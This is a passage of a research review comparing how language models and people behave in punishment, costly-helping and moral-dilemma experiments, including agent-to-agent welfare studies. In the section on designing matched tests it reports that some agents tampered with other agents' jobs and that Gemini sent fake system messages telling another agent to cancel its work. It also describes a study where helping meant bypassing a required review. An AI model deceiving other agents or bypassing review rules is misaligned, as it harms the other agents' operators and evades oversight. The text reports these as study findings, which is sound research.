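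Researchers could check this by replacing the model's rating with a different number before it chooses. If punishment changed with the substituted number, the written rating would be at least partly causing the punishment. Evidence for an emotion-like state behind the rating would have to come from the model's internal activity.

The paper's claim that models "prioritise emotion over cost" has a related weakness. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict each group's choices and measured how much each factor contributed to the predictions. Price contributed 31% for people and between 11% and 28% for the language models. The pleasantness rating was the largest factor for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, at 43% and 41%. But a model's rating depends partly on how unfair the split is, so some of the influence attributed to the rating may come from the unfairness. The finding about price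 is more reliable because the researchers varied the price independently of the split.

A model's numerical rating is therefore decent evidence that it can match situations to the feelings people would report. But models can fail even at this, as GPT-3.5 did when it gave negative ratings to equal splits.

### Reasoning before choosing

o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested how this affects contributions and punishment. They took their title from a 2012 study in which people who decided faster contributed more to a shared pool, a result whose interpretation researchers still dispute.

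GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, first played a single round with three other players. It could contribute all of its 100 points or none, and each contributed point returned 0.5 points to each of the four players. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when it had to write 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again reduced contributions by 58%.

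The content of the reasoning steps may matter as much as their number. In one trial, GPT-4o planned five steps, and the last was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". There was nothing about self-interest in the prompt, so in that trial, at least, GPT-4o added a goal while reasoning, as well as working out consequences.

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary and reasoning versions of models from four developers. In their third-party game, one participant takes points from another, who loses 50. The model, as the third party, can pay 6 of its 100 points to remove 30 from the taker.

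| Ordinary and reasoning version | Contributed to the pool | Punished as a third party |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% and 20% | 98% and 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% and 2% | 100% and 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% and 0% | 95% and 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 99% and 93% | higher with extended thinking |

Reasoning versions contributed less in all four families, though the drop for Claude was small. They punished less in two families and more in the other two. The versions compared may differ in other ways, so the experiment with GPT-4o is better evidence that reasoning itself has an effect.

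Li and Shirado's results agree with those of Liu and colleagues in one respect, as both suggest that reasoning makes a model give more weight to its own payoff. In *Outraged AI*, the reasoning models responded more to the price of punishment than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 did, and in Li and Shirado's games, reasoning models kept more for themselves.

Neither study shows that reasoning generally reduces punishment. Both tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and R1 punished in all of Li and Shirado's third-party trials. R1 could still be sensitive to price, because 6 points is a low price for punishing a serious offence. Li and Shirado used a single price, so they could not measure how punishment changes with price.

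The two papers seem to disagree more sharply about what the change means. Liu and colleagues describe reasoning models as closer to people, while Li and Shirado describe them as greedy, but both descriptions can be true. People contribute an average of 37.7% of their points in public goods games, according to a 2003 meta-analysis by Jennifer Zelmer. o1's 20% is nearer to this than GPT-4o's 96%, although an all-or-nothing choice is only roughly comparable. For DeepSeek, however, V3's 23% is nearer than R1's zero.

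When a group can use sanctions, people contribute far more, and the ordinary models behave more like them. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, people contributed an average of 18.3 points, the ordinary models between 13.7 and 18.7, and o1-mini 5.4. More reasoning did not always reduce contributions, since o3-mini's average rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 as the researchers increased its reasoning effort, though the last figure comes from a single run.

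Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Third-party punishment was one of the 38 games, but the main results concern cooperation. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer predicted them better than size, generation or reasoning ability. These rates are not directly comparable, because Opus 4.6 and the other frontier models played only against fixed strategies, while the smaller models also played each other.

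The newer models also differed in how they behaved at the end of a game. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. In the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with the same conflict between individual and joint payoffs, people typically settle into cooperating between 10% and 20% of the time in the last round.

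## Helping another at a cost

In costly helping, the subject gives up something, such as money or its own work, to make someone better off, whereas in third-party punishment it pays to make someone worse off. The experimenter has to vary both the recipient's need and how much the subject must give up to help. A subject may help when it loses a penny but refuse when it loses a pound, and one that helps just as often when the recipient doesn't need it is probably not responding to need. Researchers have built such tasks for people, rats and apes, and more recently for language models.

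### Trading money against pain

In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) had people trade money for themselves against electric shocks to either themselves or a stranger. According to Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others*, the researchers randomly assigned 160 adults to be deciders or receivers and paired them anonymously. They set the shocks at each person's pain threshold, making them painful but tolerable, and told the deciders this.

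Each decider then sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. One choice might be between 7 shocks with £10 and 10 shocks with £15. The decider always got the money, but in half of the choices the receiver got the shocks. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices. They kept the decisions secret, so deciders had no reason to fear blame or retaliation.

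| Average price of one shock | Shock to oneself | Shock to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Money people gave up to prevent it | 20p | 40p |
| Money people wanted for adding it | 30p | 50p |

People therefore gave up twice as much to spare a stranger as to spare themselves, a pattern researchers call hyperaltruism. They also took longer over choices that affected the stranger. But when they could donate some of their winnings to charity afterwards, they gave only 20% on average, so their concern about causing pain did not carry over to giving money.

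Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, set out the formula that best described the choices:

**V = (1 − κ) × (extra money) − κ × (extra shocks)**

V is the value of the more harmful option relative to the other. The weight κ lies between 0 and 1, and each person has one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's. The probability of choosing the more harmful option is 1/(1 + e^(−βV)), where a larger β makes the person's choices more predictable.

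When V is 0, the decider is equally likely to choose either option, and the extra money per extra shock equals κ/(1 − κ). With money in pounds, 40p a shock corresponds to a κ of about 0.29, and 20p to about 0.17. A decider with a κ of 0.29 for the stranger's pain would be equally likely to accept or refuse £1.20 for giving the stranger three extra shocks, and would usually accept £5.

We cannot infer a decider's motive from the price. They may weigh a stranger's pain more heavily than their own, or they may value money less when it comes from hurting someone. Yu and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study that supports the second explanation. In the more hyperaltruistic deciders, a brain region that responds to rewards reacted less to money earned by shocking the receiver. Responses to the receiver's pain did not predict who was hyperaltruistic.

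The result also depends on what the subject gives up. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, replicated hyperaltruism with 63 people, then reversed the exchange so that the subject took the shocks and another person got the money. People accepted far fewer of these offers. Those who gave up the most money to spare someone pain were no more willing than others to take shocks so that someone else could earn money.

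Even the description of the cost can affect people's choices. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, people showed no extra concern for the stranger when they stood to lose money instead of gaining it. But this extra concern does seem to occur without real shocks. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, people only imagined the shocks and the money, much as a language model would have to. They chose the less painful option in 46% of trials when the shocks were for someone else and 37% when the shocks were for themselves.

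### Five models and their fellow agents

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) is a study of how language models treat one another. It comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. The researchers define welfare regard as a tendency to take others' possible gains and losses into account for the others' own sake, whether or not those others are useful to anyone. They put five models into seven settings and counted behaviour that looked like welfare regard.

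- In the queue-sharing task, the subject has six computing jobs of about 18 minutes each in a queue, with just enough time to finish them all. A second agent has six jobs of about 3 minutes each, and can finish none of them unless the subject gives up a place. The prompt doesn't mention sharing. Whenever a subject gave up a job, that job could still have finished, so no concession was free.
- In the struggling-peer task, the subject has a programming job with a fixed deadline and access to a forum for AI agents. Another agent is failing at a very hard proof and posts about how badly it is going, as its own prompt encourages it to. Two language models judged whether the subject comforted or praised this agent, and whether it offered to work on the proof.
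- In the conversation-review task, the subject reads a conversation in which one agent insults another while asking for coding help. It can let the conversation continue or step in. The prompt states that stepping in will leave about 30 other conversations unreviewed.

| Model | Own jobs given up | Comforted or praised the peer | Offered the peer help | Stepped in over insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
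| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19% | 15% | 3% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 5% | 3% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 22% | 29% | 62% |
| Grok 4.3 | 34% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Kimi K3 | 18% | 30% | 12% | 56% |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the highest overall rate, at 38%, and the other four models range from 27% to 32%, but Opus leads in none of these columns. The overall rate is an unweighted average of nine very different measures. Two of them come from a setting in which the model designs an experiment on another model, where Opus often raised concerns about the other model's welfare or added protections, such as a way for it to stop. Without those two measures, the averages are 38% for Gemini, 36% for Kimi, 34% for both Grok and Opus, and 24% for GPT-5.5. Opus's lead therefore depends on how much experiment design should count in a measure of helping.

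Some of the low rates are also hard to interpret. Grok never comforted the struggling peer, but it spent most of those sessions posting the same idle status messages and almost never engaged with the other agent's posts. Cassel and colleagues call this a failure to engage and do not conclude that Grok declines to comfort others. Grok gave up the most jobs in the queue-sharing task.

### Raising the cost

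*Inter-AI morality* (Caviola, Kaiser, Allen and Sebo, 2026) sets out a research agenda on how AI systems treat one another. According to Cassel and colleagues, its open questions include how a model's regard for others depends on how much it must give up to help them and on the recipient's identity. The agenda covers pairs, small groups, organisations and whole populations, but Cassel and colleagues tested mainly pairs.

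To measure the effect of cost, they varied the number of conversations that would go unreviewed if Opus stepped in over the insults.

| Conversations left unreviewed | Opus stepped in |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 30 | 48% |
| 60 | 35% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 200 | 18% |

This response curve is smooth and crosses 50% at a cost of about 28 conversations, but it covers only three of the six test conversations. The researchers left out the other three as unresponsive because Opus stepped in at least 80% of the time at every cost. Averaged over all six, the rate at a cost of 200 would be between 49% and 59%, so the curve would cross 50% at about 200 or higher.

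It is also unclear whether Opus bears the cost. The unreviewed conversations involve the same recipient, so stepping in protects the recipient in one conversation but may leave it unprotected in others. A careful reviewer with no interests of its own might produce the same curve.

In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), the cost falls more directly on the helper. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna worked on separate tasks with no shared reward, and one needed a change to a file the other owned. The rules required approval from a reviewer who was unavailable, so the owner could help only by bypassing the review. The researchers then cut the number of turns the owner had for each task.

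| Turns per task | Tasks in which the owner helped |
|---|---|
| 15 | 86% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 4, with an instruction to help where possible | 87% |

With four turns and no instruction, owners still completed 98% of their own tasks. The last row shows that four turns were also enough to help, so inability doesn't explain the fall to zero. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the model puts its own task first when turns are scarce. This is reasonable, but the instruction may also have made owners look for requests they would otherwise have overlooked. The test covers one model, with 20 sequences of tasks in each condition. Owners that refused were also obeying the review rule, so the falling rate can't be attributed simply to less concern for the other agent.

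### Distress, role and label

Cassel and colleagues tested the effect of distress with a simplified version of the struggling-peer task. Opus had about 12 minutes left and needed nearly all of them for its own work. It could either reply to the other agent or carry on working. The other agent's message varied across five levels of distress, from steady progress to exhaustion and despair. Opus replied to at most 1.3% of messages at the three lowest levels, 95% at the fourth and 100% at the fifth.

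The sharp rise in Opus's response may reflect how much help the agent seemed to need more than how distressed it was. At the third level, the agent wrote that the proof was "just not clicking" and that it was regrouping. At the fourth, it had been stuck for hours and was starting to doubt that it could finish. Opus's response rose from 1% to 95% between these levels, although a separate model gave both messages the same distress score. Testing a message from an agent that was stuck but calm, and another from one that was upset but making progress, would help separate the effects of need and distress.

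The subject's role has a large effect too. In another setting, Opus controlled all the capacity for running software tests, and a second agent had none. Opus nearly always gave some away when the prompt made it responsible for sharing capacity among the agents, but almost never did when the prompt made it responsible for its own backlog.

Other models varied just as much between two of the settings. GPT-5.5 gave something away in 95% of sessions when it controlled the test capacity, but in only 3% when it controlled a purchasing budget. Kimi's rates were 98% and 4%. In both settings, the model could fully meet the other agent's need by leaving one or two of its own six items undone. The most likely reason for the gap is that the model's instruction in the test-capacity setting was to do what the situation called for, while its instruction in the purchasing setting was to complete its assigned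 purchases. But the settings also differ in other ways, and nobody has isolated the instruction's effect for these models.

The researchers also used the purchasing task to test whether Opus responded to the recipient's behaviour or to its name. They paired Opus with another Opus or with GPT-5.5, and labelled each recipient correctly in half of the sessions and wrongly in the other half. They ran 80 sessions for each combination.

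| Recipient's actual model | Opus gave when the label was Claude Opus 4.8 | Opus gave when the label was GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 26% |

GPT-5.5 got the money 51% of the time when it was labelled as Claude, while Claude got it 15% of the time when it was labelled as GPT-5.5. The actual model made almost no difference once the researchers averaged over the labels.

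People also favour those close to them. In *Social discounting of pain*, people divided pain between themselves and others at different social distances. They put the closest person ahead of themselves, treated the fifth closest about the same as themselves, and put themselves ahead of the forty-fifth. But this may be a poor parallel for Opus's favouritism. In one session where Opus gave the money, a summary of its reasoning described both desks as "effectively run by copies of me". A model that counts the recipient as itself is not clearly helping another. No human subject faces that situation.

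Cassel and colleagues warn that they lack strong evidence that concern for the recipient caused any of this behaviour. A model could comfort an agent because it avoids distressed-sounding text in general, or because it imitates polite people. It could share resources because its training made it broadly helpful, or because it assumes that both agents have the same goal. In the conversation-review task, the prompt also included an instruction to keep conversations healthy, so the model may have stepped in simply to follow that instruction.

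### A helping task for people and models

Neither study tested people, so neither shows whether models help more or less than people do. Most people don't know what a cancelled computing job is worth, so a like-for-like comparison needs simpler tasks than the original ones.

Suppose each subject has 20 invoices to check and 20 moves, and each invoice takes one move. (The limit is in moves instead of minutes because models work faster than people.) Another worker is stuck and will finish nothing without help. The subject can help by giving up a stated number of moves, which leaves that many of its own invoices unchecked. This cost varies between rounds from 0 to 16 moves, but the help always lets the other worker finish the same amount of work. The design does not settle whether a lost move is a real cost to a model.

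The experimenter could instead let subjects decide how much to give. In *Moral Chivalry*, people chose how much of £1 to give up on each trial to prevent a shock to someone else. This method yields more information per trial but suits models less well, because they often settle on a conventional amount. In the test-capacity task, 325 of the 403 subjects that gave anything gave exactly what the other agent needed to finish. Offering a yes-or-no choice at several fixed amounts avoids this problem.

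People and artificial agents also have to be tested with the same kind of recipient. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 people in the United States played the AI Harm Game with GPT-4o. In each of three rounds, they could harm the model for a small bonus or refrain. The model vividly simulated suffering if they harmed it and thanked them if they refrained. Most participants doubted that AI systems can suffer, but on average they harmed the model in only 1.4 of the three rounds, and they became less willing to harm it in later rounds.

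People therefore sometimes show concern for an AI recipient, but there is no reason to assume that this equals their concern for a person. If a study compared people helping people with models helping models, a difference could come from the subjects or from the recipients. To separate these effects, the study should test both people and models with human and AI recipients. The AI recipient should have no brand name, because Opus responded strongly to labels.

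The recipient's messages should also be the same for every participant, because live recipients behave too differently. In the queue-sharing task, Grok asked for a place in 23% of sessions, while the other models asked in 86% to 100%. Some agents tampered with jobs, and Gemini sometimes sent fake system messages telling the other agent to cancel its work. With fixed messages, the experimenter can vary distress and the need for help separately. The recipient's reaction should stay hidden until the last round, because thanks or simulated suffering could change later choices.

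People and models should both know what the helper gives up, what the recipient gains, that the helper will get nothing in return, and that the recipient will never learn who decided. The instructions should describe the subject's role to both groups in the same neutral words. A practice round and a short quiz would show whether each subject has understood the rules. People remember earlier rounds, so a model should play all its rounds in one conversation.

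Much of this is already standard in human experiments. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, people did practice trials of the shock task, learned that their choices were anonymous, and expected the experimenters to carry out one randomly chosen decision. But the receiver was a confederate working with the experimenters. A matched study could avoid that deception by sending the fixed messages on behalf of real people and agents that are actually running, and giving one of them the help from a randomly chosen round.

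After the last choice, the experimenter would ask every subject what helping required them to give up, whether the recipient had seemed real, and whether the study had seemed to be about helping. These questions should come last because questions during a task can change the choices, as Liu and colleagues found with punishment. Cassel and colleagues also waited until afterwards to ask Opus what constraints it had worked under, and all 480 answers mentioned the number of conversations left unreviewed. After these questions, the experimenter would explain the purpose of the study and the fixed messages to everyone who took part.

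### The half-helping cost

Based on the formula for the shock task, we can compare the groups by finding the cost at which a subject is as likely to help as not. In the invoice task, this half-helping cost is the number of unchecked invoices at which the helping rate falls to 50%. The numbers below are invented.

| Invoices left unchecked | People helping a person | People helping an AI | Model helping a person | Model helping an AI |
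|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 40% | 95% | 60% |
| 8 | 50% | 25% | 80% | 40% |
| 16 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| **Half-helping cost** | **8** | **2** | **12** | **6** |

When no tested cost gives a rate of exactly 50%, a straight line between the two nearest points provides an estimate of the cost that would. For an AI recipient, the model's rate falls from 60% at a cost of 4 to 40% at a cost of 8, so the estimate is 6, halfway between them.

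When the recipient is the same, the model's half-helping cost is higher than people's, at 12 against 8 for helping a person and 6 against 2 for helping an AI. A study that compared people helping a person with the model helping an AI would find half-helping costs of 8 and 6, and might conclude instead that people are more willing to make sacrifices.

The half-helping cost can mislead when a group rarely helps even for free. In the example, only 70% of people help an AI at no cost, so a small cost brings the rate down to 50%. The experimenter can also calculate the cost at which each group falls to half of its own starting rate. People helping an AI fall from 70% to 35% at a cost of about 5.3, while the figure for the model is still 6. By this measure, the two groups are almost equally sensitive to cost, and they differ mostly in how often they help for free. The two measures also give different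 results for the owners in Choudhury and colleagues' study, whose helping fell to half of its starting rate at 8 turns but would have crossed 50% at about 9, so a study should specify its measure in advance.

A real study would also have to estimate the uncertainty in these numbers. Cassel and colleagues ran part of the conversation-review task twice with identical settings, and some of Opus's rates differed by as much as 35 percentage points between the runs. In the invented table, a shift of that size could move the number of invoices at which the model helps an AI half the time from 6 to below 3. The experimenter would therefore need to repeat the full set of trials several times before treating a gap of a few invoices as a difference between people and models.

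## Moral dilemmas: judgements and actions

Written moral dilemmas are the easiest behavioural experiment to give to a language model, since they need only a text and a question. In the best-known one, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the reader says whether to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude 12 scenarios from earlier human studies through the ordinary web interface, with the original wording and answer options. When a model replied that it had no moral preferences, the researchers told it to choose from the options anyway.

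Written dilemmas leave out much of what makes a moral choice hard in practice. Nothing is at stake, and the text gives the relevant facts, such as how many people will die and what would save them, which someone in a real emergency would have to work out. A dilemma therefore measures what a subject judges to be right, or at most what it says it would do.

### A preference for inaction and for "no"

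In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in four studies, asking the models either to advise a person or to answer as a person would. In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. As Dolan (2025) explains in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, nine were collective-action problems (such as whether to save water in a drought), which set self-interest against the good of a group. The other 13 set a utilitarian answer, which weighs costs and benefits, against a deontological one, which follows a moral rule even when breaking it would do more good.

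In the collective-action problems, the models were more altruistic than people when altruism meant carrying on as before, but about equally altruistic when it meant taking action, such as quitting a job. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time in both cases. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant taking action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before. Greater altruism alone should have appeared in both cases, so the figures better fit a mixture of two tendencies, one towards altruism and one towards inaction, which reinforce each other when helping requires no change and roughly cancel out when it requires action.

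The same tendency appeared in the 13 moral dilemmas. People often show omission bias, a preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action, and the models showed it more strongly. In the trolley problem, this bias is hard to tell apart from following a rule against killing, because doing nothing also obeys the rule. But Dolan reports that the models favoured inaction whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule, so respect for rules can't fully explain the bias.

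In the second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas without changing the choice. They found the omission bias again, and also found that most models leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. Rewording the question could therefore reverse a model's advice. (In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4o was an exception.)

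The third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask strangers to judge their behaviour. In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. A model that leans strongly towards "no" answers "no" both to leaving the call to help and to staying on the call instead of helping. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

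### How a "no" can pass for a principle

The trolley problem shows why this matters when comparing moral judgements. Suppose a researcher asks three subjects two opposite questions about diverting the trolley.

| Subject | "Do you approve of diverting it?" | "Do you oppose diverting it?" |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a rule against killing | No | Yes |
| Wants to save the greater number | Yes | No |
| Leans towards "no" | No | No |

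The third subject looks like a rule-follower if the researcher asks only the first question, and like a utilitarian if the researcher asks only the second. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of research on moral dilemmas, points out that psychologists habitually classify "do nothing" answers as deontological. They can then mistake a bias towards one word for respect for a moral rule.

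Real models give each answer with some probability, and Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates a model's view from its response to the wording. Suppose a model says "yes" 20% of the time when asked if it approves of diverting the trolley, and "no" 70% of the time when asked if it opposes this. It then supports diverting the trolley 20% of the time under one wording and 70% under the other:

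**Stance = 0.20 + 0.70 − 1 = −0.10**

**Pull of the wording = 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50**

Both numbers range from −1 to 1. A negative stance means the model opposes diverting the trolley, and a negative pull means it leans towards answering "no". This model is close to undecided, but a study that used only the first question would report that it refused to sacrifice one person for five in 80% of trials.

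Huang applied this method to ten newer models and 20 dilemmas, most of them from Cheung and colleagues' materials, and collected 1.35 million answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking had the largest overall pull, at −0.91, made up of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards whichever option came last. The lean towards "no" is common but not universal. Sonnet 5 leaned towards "yes", and Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting showed little bias of any kind.

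It was also strongest in the dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, and it disappeared where the model clearly favoured one side. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words, they committed to one option in 97.5% of responses. These decisions agreed well with the models' ratings of how acceptable each option was (median correlation 0.87). The models' judgements were thus fairly stable, but the yes-or-no format had obscured them.

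### The effect of chatbot training

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The first had only learned to continue text, the second was fine-tuned (trained further) to work as a chatbot, and the third, called Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases.

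This is good evidence that chatbot training produced the biases in Llama, because all three versions share the same initial training, but it doesn't identify which part was responsible. Centaur's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Centaur was trained on people's choices and people don't have the "no" bias. The first version would appear unbiased if it answered almost at random, so its result is stronger evidence if its answers also varied sensibly from one dilemma to another.

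One of the researchers, Maximilian Maier, told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's responses is not enough to detect such biases. In the trolley example, someone who rates a thoughtful refusal to divert the trolley cannot know that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question.

### What people say and what they do

People's answers to moral dilemmas also depend on whether they are asked what is acceptable or what they would do. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people considered 24 dilemmas. Some were asked whether an act was acceptable, and others whether they would do it. A close relationship with the potential victim had more influence on what people said they would do than on what they judged acceptable. But both groups were answering hypothetical questions.

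*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) compared hypothetical answers with real choices. Each participant in the real version received £20 and made 20 decisions about electric shocks to another person. Paying £1 stopped a shock, paying less weakened it, and paying nothing left it at full strength. At the end, participants could multiply their remaining money by up to ten, up to a total of £200. They met the receiver beforehand, felt a mild sample shock, and watched the receiver's hand react to each shock on what they believed was live video. The receiver was working with the experimenters, and the videos were recordings.

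Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said whether they would spend the money to spare the other person.

| | Hypothetical choice | Real choice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 26 | 20 |
| Average amount kept, out of £20 | £1.53 | £12.52 |
| Participants who kept anything | 7% | 100% |

Most people surveyed about the experiment did not expect this. Of 88 respondents who had not taken part in it, 74% predicted that participants would keep less money when the choice was real.

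The two versions also differed in format. The hypothetical group answered one question about the whole sum, while the real group made 20 separate decisions. FeldmanHall and colleagues therefore tested three more hypothetical versions, each closer to the real one. The first was a longer description, and the second took people through all 20 decisions on a computer. In the third, participants also met the receiver and felt the sample shock, but the money and the later shocks were still imaginary.

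The amount people kept rose with each version, and the last group kept about as much as the people who played for real money. That group had only 15 members, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that the thin written description misled people more than the absence of real money did. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, which reports a different comparison of real and hypothetical choices, proposes that this may be because being in a situation arouses emotions that reading about it does not.

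Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a real version of the trolley problem. A student entered a laboratory and saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% did not press the button, compared with 34% of 83 students who only read about it. No mouse received a shock. Afterwards, students on average estimated a 55% chance that the shocks were fake, though most had still found the decision very uncomfortable.

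People caused more harm in their real choices than in their written answers in the first experiment, and less in the second, where pressing the button spared four mice overall. But in both, their written answers followed a rule against actively harming others more closely than their actions did. A researcher with only the written answers would have overestimated how closely people follow that rule when they act.

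Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether students' answers to ten standard dilemmas predicted their choice about the mice. The answers predicted the hypothetical choice, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no association). For the real choice, the ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. However, students who favoured sacrificing one to save several in the standard dilemmas felt less doubt and discomfort about the real decision. Critics replied that the two ratios were not significantly different, and Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that their study was too small to settle the point.

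A larger experiment, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, gave 794 people a similar choice with human victims and real shocks. Two people would get a painful shock unless the participant redirected it to a third. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn explains that participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier. To redirect the shock, they had to walk up to the third person and press a button on that person's shoulder. The earlier answers predicted the real choices, but the relationship was moderate according to the paper and "only very modest" according to Bostyn. When participants faced the same choice again, about a third of them switched, mostly to share out the pain more fairly.

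### What models say and what they do

Researchers can also ask a model that works as an agent for a verdict and then for an action. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* does this with moral dumbfounding, a paradigm that uses harmless acts most people condemn, such as the one in the title. In the first study, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 judged these acts much as people do, though slightly more leniently, and were less inclined than people to prevent them. As with people, a model's rating of how wrong an act was depended on its rating of how much the act bothered it, not on its rating of how harmful the act was.

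In the second study, the researchers tested GPT-5 in an agentic mode, where users asked it to help carry out the acts. GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but often helped with them. In a control scenario where the user had an explicitly malicious purpose, it always refused. The researchers conclude that language models do not reliably act on their moral evaluations, especially when the act is harmless.

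A more charitable explanation is that GPT-5's verdict was about the user's act, while its action was a decision about whether to help, and the two can reasonably differ. Someone may find it disgusting to eat a dead pet and still think the owner is free to do it. A librarian who disapproves of a book will usually still lend it. To show a conflict between judgement and action, the researchers would need to ask GPT-5 whether helping would be wrong, and then see whether it helped anyway.

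The refusals in the control scenario suggest that harm affects GPT-5's actions more than its verdicts on taboo acts do. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so the refusals may be a learned response to signs of malice that doesn't draw on the process that produces the verdicts. Either way, the user's malicious intent was a good predictor of whether GPT-5 would help, unlike the model's condemnation of a harmless act.

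### When a verdict predicts conduct

People's judgements seem to predict their actions better when they have little to gain personally. Most students said they would redirect the shock away from the five mice, and most of those who faced real mice did so. By contrast, people who imagined trading money against someone else's pain expected to give up nearly all the money, but those who really had the money kept more than half. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this explanation is tentative. There is firmer evidence that predictions improve when the question describes the situation in detail, and that they may hold only for the first of several decisions.

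A researcher studying a language model first has to establish that the model has a stable verdict, by asking the question in both directions or letting the model answer in its own words. The question must also be about the model's own act, in the role it will have when it acts. In Cassel and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.5 nearly always shared in one setting and almost never in another, so no single verdict about sharing could have predicted its behaviour.

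A matched test would present each dilemma to the model twice, in separate conversations. In one, the researcher would ask the model what it should do. In the other, the researcher would give it the tools to act without asking for its opinion. Studies of people usually look at whether the individuals who favour an act also perform it. With a single model, the researcher would instead look at whether it acts most often in the dilemmas where its answers most favour acting.

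Even if a model's verdicts correctly rank dilemmas by how often it acts, they could still be too high or too low. Suppose a model favours acting in 20%, 40% and 60% of its answers to three dilemmas, but acts in 50%, 70% and 90% of trials. The ranking is correct, but the verdicts are 30 percentage points too low for each dilemma. The students' written answers about the mice were also too low, by 18 points, so studies of people or models should report the size of this gap as well as the correlation.

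## What counts as a cost for an artificial agent

Altruism tasks measure what the subject gives up. A student who gives away 30 dollars has less to spend, but nothing changes for a language model that gives away 30 imaginary dollars. The sum may still affect the model's answer, as numbers in a prompt often do, but that doesn't make it a cost.

Three checks help to establish whether a loss is a cost to a subject:

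- **Avoidance:** the subject avoids the loss when it would gain nothing by accepting it.
- **Size:** the subject tries harder to avoid a large loss than a small one.
- **Exchange:** the subject accepts the loss for enough of something else it pursues, and demands more in return for a larger loss.

A chess program passes all three checks with its pieces. It doesn't give up a knight for nothing, it protects its queen more than its pawns, and it will sacrifice any of them to win the game. A subject that passes therefore takes the loss into account when it chooses, but may not feel anything about it.

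### Imaginary money

Losing money would be a cost to a model if it prevented the model from doing something it otherwise does. For example, an agent that has to buy supplies from a fixed budget can buy less after giving money away. Giving money away in a typical dictator game has no such effect, because the model never gets to spend what it keeps.

If imaginary money mattered to models, promising it might make them work harder. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) offered 23 models imaginary payment for correct answers in eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers and solving sudokus. The offer had no detectable effect on accuracy. But some tasks left little room for improvement, since the models averaged 100% on addition without the offer. On sudoku they averaged 25%, perhaps because they lacked ability rather than effort.

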